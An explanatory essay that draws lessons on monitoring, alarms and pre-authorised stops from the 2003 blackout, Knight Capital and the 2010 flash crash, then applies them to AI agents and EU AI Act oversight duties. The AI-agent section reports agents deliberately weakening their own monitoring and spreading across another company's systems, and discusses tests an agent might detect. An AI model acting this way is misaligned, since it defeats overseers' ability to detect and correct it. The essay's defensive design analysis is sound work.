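Operators in the control room had other clues. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59, and charts drew flat lines. One operator's log has an entry for the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written it later. Alarms had failed before, and one employee told investigators that this was not unusual. Operators took more than 90 minutes to begin to suspect the alarm software, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report from the industry body that set standards for the grid.

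### A grid model left switched off

FirstEnergy also had an outside overseer, MISO, the reliability coordinator for its part of the Midwest. MISO used a computer model called a state estimator, which normally calculated the flows on the grid from measurements every five minutes. A second program used the results to project what would happen if another line or power station failed.

At about 12:15 the model's results stopped matching the measurements. An analyst found that the model was treating a disconnected line as if it were in service. He switched off the automatic five-minute runs to work on the problem. By 13:07 both programs were giving good results, and he went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on.

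MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the model failed again because it did not reflect that the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had shut down at 14:02. At 15:09 an engineer suspected this line, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. They corrected the mistake about 20 minutes later by telephoning PJM, the coordinator for the neighbouring region. The model gave a good result at 15:41 and was running automatically again by 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

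According to the Task Force, the loss of Stuart-Atlanta did not significantly affect the flow of power through FirstEnergy's lines. It mattered only because the missing update kept the model from working. MISO also received data about FirstEnergy's first major line failure, at 15:05, but its screens showed this as changes in individual circuit breakers, the switches at the ends of a line. Its staff did not realise until that evening that the line had failed.

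### What the neighbours said by telephone

Three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:41 because they touched trees that had grown too tall. None was carrying more than its rated load. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Several people called FirstEnergy's control room about the effects, including staff at American Electric Power (AEP), a neighboring utility.

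| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP reports that a line the two companies share has shut off and come back on | They have no alarm for it. They discuss it at 14:51 and take it no further |
| 15:05 | The first major line fails | They do not know |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again with confirmation from its equipment | Without an alarm, they see no problem |
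| 15:32 | The second major line fails | They do not know |
| 15:35 | Power stations begin reporting voltage spikes | Something is wrong, but probably on someone else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO warns of an overload | FirstEnergy later said that it then found the first failed line. Investigators found no record of this |
| 15:41 | The shared line fails for good | They do not know yet |
| 15:42 | A nuclear plant reports that it may soon have to disconnect | One operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
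| 15:45 | AEP reports that the shared line is out | They check and find that it is. The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 15:56 | PJM reports that another major line, Sammis-Star, is dangerously overloaded | They cannot confirm it and think AEP has lost equipment |

AEP's first call was the best clue to the alarm failure. A line shutting off and coming back on is not an emergency, but it should have set off an alarm in FirstEnergy's control room. If AEP was right about the line, FirstEnergy's alarms were not working. FirstEnergy's operators instead took the missing alarm as evidence that AEP was wrong. Their confidence also affected AEP, whose staff decided at 15:20 to treat their own equipment's reading as a "fluke".

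Nobody in the control room connected the calls. The operators rarely told one another about them and kept separate handwritten logs, and one operator worked across the hall. The room also had no wall map of the lines. Many other control rooms use one, and it might have shown where the failures were.

Outside FirstEnergy, the response was also too slow. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to cut some of the power sales passing through the area, which usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. The line the cut was meant to protect failed six minutes later. The Task Force calculates that even a timely cut would have had little effect, because most of the power on that line was going to local customers.

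A better remedy was to disconnect some customers around Cleveland and Akron, which is called load shedding. Cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts before 15:41 might not have saved the shared line, which was already touching a tree, but it would have saved Sammis-Star. The cut FirstEnergy needed to make grew with each line that failed, and by 16:05 it was 1,500 megawatts.

### Seven minutes that no operator could manage

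Sammis-Star shut off at 16:05:57, although it had touched nothing. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line in case of a short circuit, had mistaken the overload for one. In simplified form, the relay calculates

apparent impedance = voltage ÷ current

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio of voltage to current normally indicates a fault. On the Sammis-Star line, the voltage was about 90.8% of normal and the current was about 120% of the line's rating. The ratio was therefore about 76% (0.908 ÷ 1.2) of its value at normal voltage and full rated current, which was low enough for the relay to act.

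Over the next five minutes, relays of this kind disconnected another thirteen important lines. At first the grid settled after each loss, but from 16:09 the power swings became too violent for it to settle. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

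The final report concludes that nobody could have stopped the spread in the last seven minutes, after 16:05:57, but it is less consistent about whether automatic systems could have. One passage rules this out, while another suggests that automatic load shedding in northeast Ohio, had it existed, might have acted by 16:09:06 and reduced or prevented the later overloads.

### The two failures stage by stage

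The table applies the timing condition from the database example to both companies.

| | Knight, 2012 | FirstEnergy, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 89 minutes before the first bad trade. After that, every minute adds to the loss | 94 minutes from AEP's first call to the loss of Sammis-Star |
| Detection | A system reports the error from 8:01. Managers see the positions at the open | AEP's equipment records a fault by 14:32. FirstEnergy's alarms are dead |
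| Notification | 97 emails that staff do not read | Telephone calls to the operators, and automatic pages to the computer staff |
| Understanding | Staff misjudge the fault and spread it to seven more servers | The operators realise at about 15:45 that their own system is in trouble |
| Decision | No rule on when to disconnect | Nobody orders load shedding |
| Effect | SMARS stays connected for about 45 minutes | FirstEnergy can disconnect few customers remotely |

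FirstEnergy's operators took 73 of the 94 minutes to understand what was happening. They had 21 minutes left, but their plan for cutting off customers mostly required sending people out to operate switches. NERC later ordered the company to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts within ten minutes. With that ability, the operators could have decided as late as 15:56. PJM called about Sammis-Star at that time, so the call would have been in time only if they had believed it immediately.

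Knight's managers noticed their problem much sooner after it became serious than FirstEnergy did, but by then the software was making 1,500 trades a second. They would have done better to stop SMARS first and look for the cause later. At FirstEnergy, comparing the calls for a few more minutes at 15:20 would have done almost no harm and might have revealed that the alarms had failed.

Both failures began slowly and ended quickly. Knight had five days to catch the problem after it began installing the code, including 89 minutes just before the market opened. FirstEnergy's slow failure ended with seven minutes of automatic shutdowns. How fast a system normally fails is therefore a poor guide to how much time an overseer will have near the end.

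### A heartbeat for the monitoring

A heartbeat is a signal that a working system sends at regular intervals, so that people can notice when it stops. FirstEnergy could have used a test program that created an imaginary fault every minute and checked that an alarm appeared. If three alarms in a row had failed to appear, a separate machine would have sounded a buzzer in the control room. The operators would have known by about 14:18 that their alarms weren't working, about 48 minutes before the first major line failed.

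The test has to cover the whole path from the incoming data to the operator's screen. A signal that only confirmed the software was running would have looked normal at 15:08, as the diagnostics did. The check for missing alarms should also run on separate equipment, because the alarm program was still stalled when FirstEnergy's backup server took it over. And the warning has to reach the people who depend on the alarms. The automatic pages about the computer problem went only to the computer staff. The Task Force wanted a rule barring FirstEnergy's computer staff from changing how well its monitoring tools worked unless the operators knew and consented.

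A similar idea would have helped at MISO. The screen could have shown "last automatic run: 12:15" in large figures, or the software could have resumed its five-minute runs by itself after half an hour. Knight's position screen also needed a timestamp, so that managers could see how far behind its figures were. But a heartbeat shows only that the monitoring works, and people can still miss its warnings, as when 97 messages went unread at Knight even though the email system was working.

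### Stops authorised in advance

Knight could have agreed before 1 August that if SMARS bought or sold more shares than customers had ordered, it would disconnect automatically and anyone on duty could disconnect it by hand. The SEC lists a comparison of outgoing and incoming orders among the controls Knight lacked. Nobody would have needed to know about Power Peg or the eighth server to follow this rule. Staff wouldn't have had to spend time during the incident working out what the excess trading meant and deciding how to respond, because they would have done both beforehand.

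Knight's failed repair also helps show why the action to authorise is a stop that should work under every likely explanation of the problem. Removing the new code would have helped only if that code had been at fault, but disconnecting SMARS would have ended the unwanted trades whichever server or program was responsible. Disconnecting it would have delayed some customers' orders, and Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought by mistake.

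FirstEnergy's operators already had the authority to shed load, and NERC's policies required them to do so when the grid needed it. But the company had never experienced a major disturbance and had not trained them for one on a simulator. Some other regions used automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the voltage falls too low. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes an investigator, Silverstein, who said that cutting 1,500 megawatts would have kept the blackout "a local Ohio problem".

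Operators may also fear being blamed. If they had cut off customers at 15:50 and saved the grid, those customers could have complained about losing power, and nobody could have pointed to the blackout that had been prevented. The Task Force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under an approved plan. It also asked regulators to state publicly that doing so is not a sign of failure.

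### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

If a firm isn't ready to authorise a full stop, a short pause may be enough. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. The best-documented pause that day was in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 of these contracts between 14:32 and 14:45, New York time, while many others were also selling.

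In *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*, Donohue (2010) told regulators what happened next. He was chief executive of CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades. At 14:45:28 the price fell 12.75 points in half a second. It fell the last 6 points in five thousandths of a second, as falling prices triggered stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next.

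An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (CME Group, 2010). When trading resumed, the price was 0.75 points higher, and within three minutes it had risen by more than 40 points.

The five-second pause worked without anyone having to know the cause of the fall. It gave buyers time to place orders before the next stop order could lower the price again. Five seconds is short for a person, but it was a thousand times as long as the last part of the fall. According to FOW, the fund manager's program kept selling until 14:51, even as the market rose.

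CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' report, quoted by Drum (2010), also states that selling pressure eased during the pause and prices then stabilised. A single event can't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. Individual shares offer a rough comparison. Donohue notes that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, but both continued to fall, probably because orders moved to other exchanges without a matching restriction. Accenture traded at one cent at 14:47:54. His third example, 3M, is weaker support, because by his own figures its price reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange acted.

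During the E-mini pause, sellers of that contract had no other exchange to use, while the restrictions on individual shares could divert orders to places with fewer buyers. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* says that exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades afterwards. The SEC and the exchanges began a trial of five-minute halts, on every exchange, for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. An advisory committee thought the E-mini pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

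### What a false stop costs

A stop is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the fault is real, *L* is the loss the stop would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Suppose that disconnecting SMARS for ten minutes would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business and goodwill. Ten minutes of unwanted trading cost about $102 million, so disconnecting it was worthwhile if the chance of a real fault was above 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. For the blackout, a rough comparison is 1,500 megawatts of disconnected customers against the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area that the blackout affected. The threshold is then about 2.4%, ignoring how long each group would have been without power.

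These low thresholds support stopping early, but they don't justify a rule that stops all the time. If Knight's rule had caused 200 false stops for every real fault, it would have cost $201 million to save $102 million. Staff would probably also have learned to override it.

False stops can also cause the failure they are meant to prevent. The relay on the Sammis-Star line was a stop authorised in advance. It worked as its designers intended, but it disconnected the line when there was no short circuit and the grid badly needed the line. Relays on other lines responded to the resulting overloads in the same way, spreading the blackout as each protected its own line.

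Weak evidence can therefore be enough to justify the least disruptive actions, but more disruptive ones should require stronger evidence. A five-second pause in trading does little harm even if nothing is wrong. Disconnecting SMARS for the morning is more disruptive, and cutting off part of a city is more disruptive still and may endanger people who rely on medical equipment. A designer can combine a brief pause with a longer stop that follows if the problem returns or nobody can explain it.

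### AI agents: fast actions in long runs

An AI agent can combine Knight's speed with FirstEnergy's long warning period. It may delete a file in a fraction of a second during a run that lasts three days. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gave signs of trouble over several weeks and then spread through Hugging Face's systems in hours. Overseers of such agents need both automatic limits on single actions and people who compare small warning signs over days.

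Limits on single actions are not enough. Knight had a control that capped the price of many orders, but none that would stop SMARS when the total grew too large. Suppose an agent may pay refunds of up to €500 each and can issue one every two seconds. Without breaking its limit, it can spend €15,000 a minute, or €7.2 million in an eight-hour night. If the refund tool also pauses after every €20,000 until a person confirms, an agent paying out at full speed stops after 80 seconds. Limits on totals work for things software can count, such as money, files or messages. They would not catch an agent that uses the wrong method to analyse data, because the error would not show up in a running total.

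People can also forget things during long runs. An engineer might switch off a noisy monitor on Friday to test an agent and leave it off all weekend, as MISO's analyst left the automatic runs off over lunch. Any such change should expire automatically and be visible to the next shift. The heartbeat also needs more protection than it would at a power company, because FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled by accident, whereas OpenAI's agents deliberately weakened their own monitoring in October 2026. The test events should come from a program the agent can't reach and look like ordinary work, so that the agent can't behave well only during tests.

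The five-second pause is only partly a model for AI agents. Buyers were already watching the E-mini market and could respond at once, but an agent's overseer may be asleep, so the agent usually has to stay paused until someone answers. That is often acceptable because a coding task, unlike a city's electricity supply, can wait until morning.

Knight's repair shows why rolling an agent back to an earlier version can be risky. If engineers restore last month's version of a misbehaving agent, they may also restore permissions they have since withdrawn. It is safer to stop the agent first and check what the old version could do before starting it.

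Safety rules for groups of agents can also cause the same kind of cascade as the relays did. Suppose 20 agents share 1,000 tasks an hour, or 50 each, and a safety rule pauses any agent that exceeds 60. If four agents stop and a scheduler gives their tasks to the remaining 16, each has 62.5 tasks an hour, so the rule pauses all of them. To avoid this, the scheduler has to leave some tasks undone when agents stop, just as grid operators shed load.

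## The EU AI Act: what must be logged, seen and reported

Knight and FirstEnergy largely chose their own displays, alarms and stops. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will make some of these compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups of high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III covers sensitive uses such as policing, hiring, credit scoring and access to essential services. An agent that helps decide who receives public benefits falls under Annex III. Most coding agents and shop agents are in neither group, so these rules don't apply to them.

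The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and it usually employs both the operator and the overseer.

### From the log to the report

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company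 compliance guide, wrongly applies this list to every high-risk system.

For other systems, engineers have to work out what to log from the purposes of logging. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each output with its circumstances, labelling data versions, and giving each training run its own identifier. This identifier links a model to its training but doesn't connect one agent's work to the next agent's.

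Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. The deployer must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay.

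Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that the overseer can understand its abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. These abilities correspond to Endsley's perception and comprehension. The article does not explicitly mention projection, although an overseer often needs to know what an agent will do next. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state.

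Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. The Act's definition, which European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance, covers incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73* gives an outer limit of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a critical infrastructure disruption or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several countries. A first report may be incomplete. The provider must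 then investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

| Who | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | What the system can do, whether it is behaving abnormally, what its output means, how to override or stop it | While the system is in use |
| Deployer | Whether the system works as the instructions describe, and whether it presents a risk | While the system is in use. It must tell the provider of a serious incident immediately, then the authority |
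| Provider | How the system performs in use, and what caused an incident | Throughout the system's life. It must report within 2, 10 or 15 days at most |
| Authority | What happened, why, and what the provider is doing about it | From the first notice. It must act within seven days of the provider's report |

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

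### New dates, draft guidance and late standards

Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force six days before that date, postponed them (European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)). Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, whose wording is unchanged, now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

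Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its model has gone on sale in the EU. A benefits office that installs an agent in 2029 could therefore use it without Article 12 logs until August 2030 if the agent first went on sale in November 2027. The agent's maker will probably update it many times before then, and the Omnibus does not specify which updates count as a significant change.

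The starting date of Article 73 is less clear. The article belongs to a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, also gives the two new dates for incident reporting. This reading is probably more workable, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

The Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. Latvijas Banka's notice, which already contains the new dates, still refers to the draft. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expects the duty to be broad, with an exception for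 sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure. Under the Act, providers in those sectors would have to report only violations of fundamental rights. The Commission must also give providers a template for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first systems must comply.

Technical standards would fill in much of the missing detail. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has listed for this purpose, the law presumes that the provider complies with the corresponding rule. In 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. ISO and IEC were drafting international standards on logging (ISO/IEC 24970) and human oversight (ISO/IEC 42105), but following these alone would not create that presumption. The Omnibus cites late standards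 as one reason for the new dates.

### An empty field in a benefits claim

Suppose a Portuguese benefits office pays housing support to 12,000 people with the help of three agents, all first sold in 2028. An intake agent reads payslips. An assessment agent recommends whether to continue each payment, and a payment agent carries out the recommendation once a caseworker approves it. Supplier A, in Ireland, built the intake agent and the language model it uses. Supplier B, in Portugal, built the other two agents on a model it rents from another company.

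On Monday 3 April 2028, supplier A updates the intake agent. When the agent can't read a payslip, it now leaves the income field empty instead of writing "unreadable". The assessment agent treats an empty field as a sign that the claimant sent no evidence, and recommends suspending the payment. By 18:00 on Thursday, when the month's payments go to the bank, the office has suspended support for 240 people, all of whom had sent a payslip.

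The caseworker is the overseer. She reviews 300 recommendations in a six-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. Her screen shows "Evidence: none received. Recommendation: suspend." She understands the recommendation, knows about automation bias and has an override button, but nothing on the screen suggests that a payslip exists.

The following Tuesday, after many complaints, she finds one of the payslips and looks for the stop button. Article 14 requires a stop that leaves the system in a safe state, but doesn't specify that state or how quickly the system must reach it. If the button only halts the payment agent and nobody restarts it, all 12,000 people will go unpaid on 4 May. Blocking new suspensions and continuing to pay everyone the previous month's amount would be safer.

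The office suspends the agents, as Article 26 requires, and asks both suppliers what happened. Supplier A's log shows that a file arrived, the income field stayed empty and the task finished. Supplier B's log shows an empty field and a correctly applied rule. Neither log records an error, though both may satisfy Article 12. Finding the cause requires comparing the two logs, but supplier A identifies files by document number and supplier B by claim number. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that records of agents' work are typically spread among parties that don't share them.

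### Who has to cooperate, and who has to report

Whether the suppliers must help join their records depends on who combined the three agents. If supplier B sold all three as one product, Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with supplier A about information, technical access and other assistance. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. If the office combined the agents under its own name, it may count as the provider of the combination. It would then need such agreements and take on the provider's other duties. If the office is only the deployer of separate systems, Article 25 does not oblige A and B to make an agreement with each other. The Act does not settle when several agents form one system. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but adds no duties specific to agents.

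Supplier A might also argue that reading payslips is only a preparatory task, which can exempt a system from the high-risk rules. The supplier would have to document that assessment and show it to the authority on request. If the intake agent were not high-risk, Article 12 would not require it to keep a log.

It is also uncertain whether anyone has to report the suspensions. Losing a month's housing support may not amount to serious harm to property. The office would find a stronger reason to report only if it checked who lost the money. If most of the unreadable payslips came from foreign employers, the suspensions may have discriminated indirectly against ethnic minorities, which EU law prohibits in social protection. If the office establishes this on 12 April, the report is due by 27 April at the latest. If the report arrives that day, the authority has until 4 May to act, which is also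 the day of the next payments. The deadlines are therefore better suited to preventing a repeat than to helping the first 240 people affected.

The reports may also go to different places. Supplier A built both the agent and its model, so under the Omnibus it reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in Ireland, where supplier A is based. Supplier B would report to the Portuguese authority, which should also hear about both systems from the benefits office. If the same update is also stopping payments in Spain, the case may be a widespread infringement with a two-day deadline, but only supplier A is likely to hear from offices in both countries.

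The office can close several of these gaps in its contracts:

| What the Act leaves open | What a contract could require |
|---|---|
| How to join the logs | All three agents record the office's claim number and one shared trace identifier |
| What an empty field means | Each agent uses agreed codes such as "unreadable" and "not sent", and refers anything else to a person |
| Access to the other supplier's logs | Each supplier hands over the relevant entries within four hours |
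| How long to keep logs beyond six months | Both suppliers keep them until the claimant can no longer appeal |
| How fast a stop must work | One switch blocks all new suspensions within a minute and keeps payments going |
| Notice of updates | Suppliers announce changes to an agent's output two weeks ahead and test them with the other agents |

The office can also compare the number of payslips it has received with the number of claims in which the assessment agent found evidence, a check that neither supplier could easily run alone. If it had done so at 18:00 on Monday, it would have had three full days before the payments went out.

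### Can anyone oversee such a system?

Critics doubt that a person can provide the oversight Article 14 describes. Srikumar and Nguyen write that the Act and other policies rely on monitoring tools that companies have not yet built for agents at scale. They cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that judging whether an agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory takes expertise in the field as well as skill at sorting alerts. Gaube and colleagues, citing research by Green, say that in some settings no human may be able to provide this oversight. Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands, so telling caseworkers about automation bias probably won't be enough.

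Defenders can reply that Article 14 is primarily a rule about design. It obliges the provider to build a system that people can oversee effectively, so if no caseworker could have noticed the missing payslips, the fault lies in the system and its screen. The deployer also has to give the caseworker the authority and support she needs, and 72 seconds per case may be too little. She can't recheck 12,000 claims, but she doesn't have to follow every step. She can also look for patterns across many outputs, such as a graph showing a sharp rise in suspensions since Monday.

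This reply is a convincing reading of the law, but it depends on somebody checking the design, and providers of benefits systems normally assess their own compliance, without an outside body. Article 14 also requires providers to give overseers the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 15 makes providers declare a system's accuracy, but no article makes them declare how often overseers catch its errors. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The office could estimate this before launch by mixing 20 unreadable payslips into an ordinary day's test cases and counting how many of the 20 wrongful suspensions caseworkers stop. If they stop only three, supplier B needs to change the screen, or the office should not let the agents suspend payments.

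Some engineers would rather limit what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that limits alone work only against failures someone has predicted. That is true of narrow limits, such as a ban on empty income fields, but not of broader ones. A rule that no suspension takes effect until 14 days after the claimant receives a letter would have protected all 240 people, even though nobody had foreseen the empty field.
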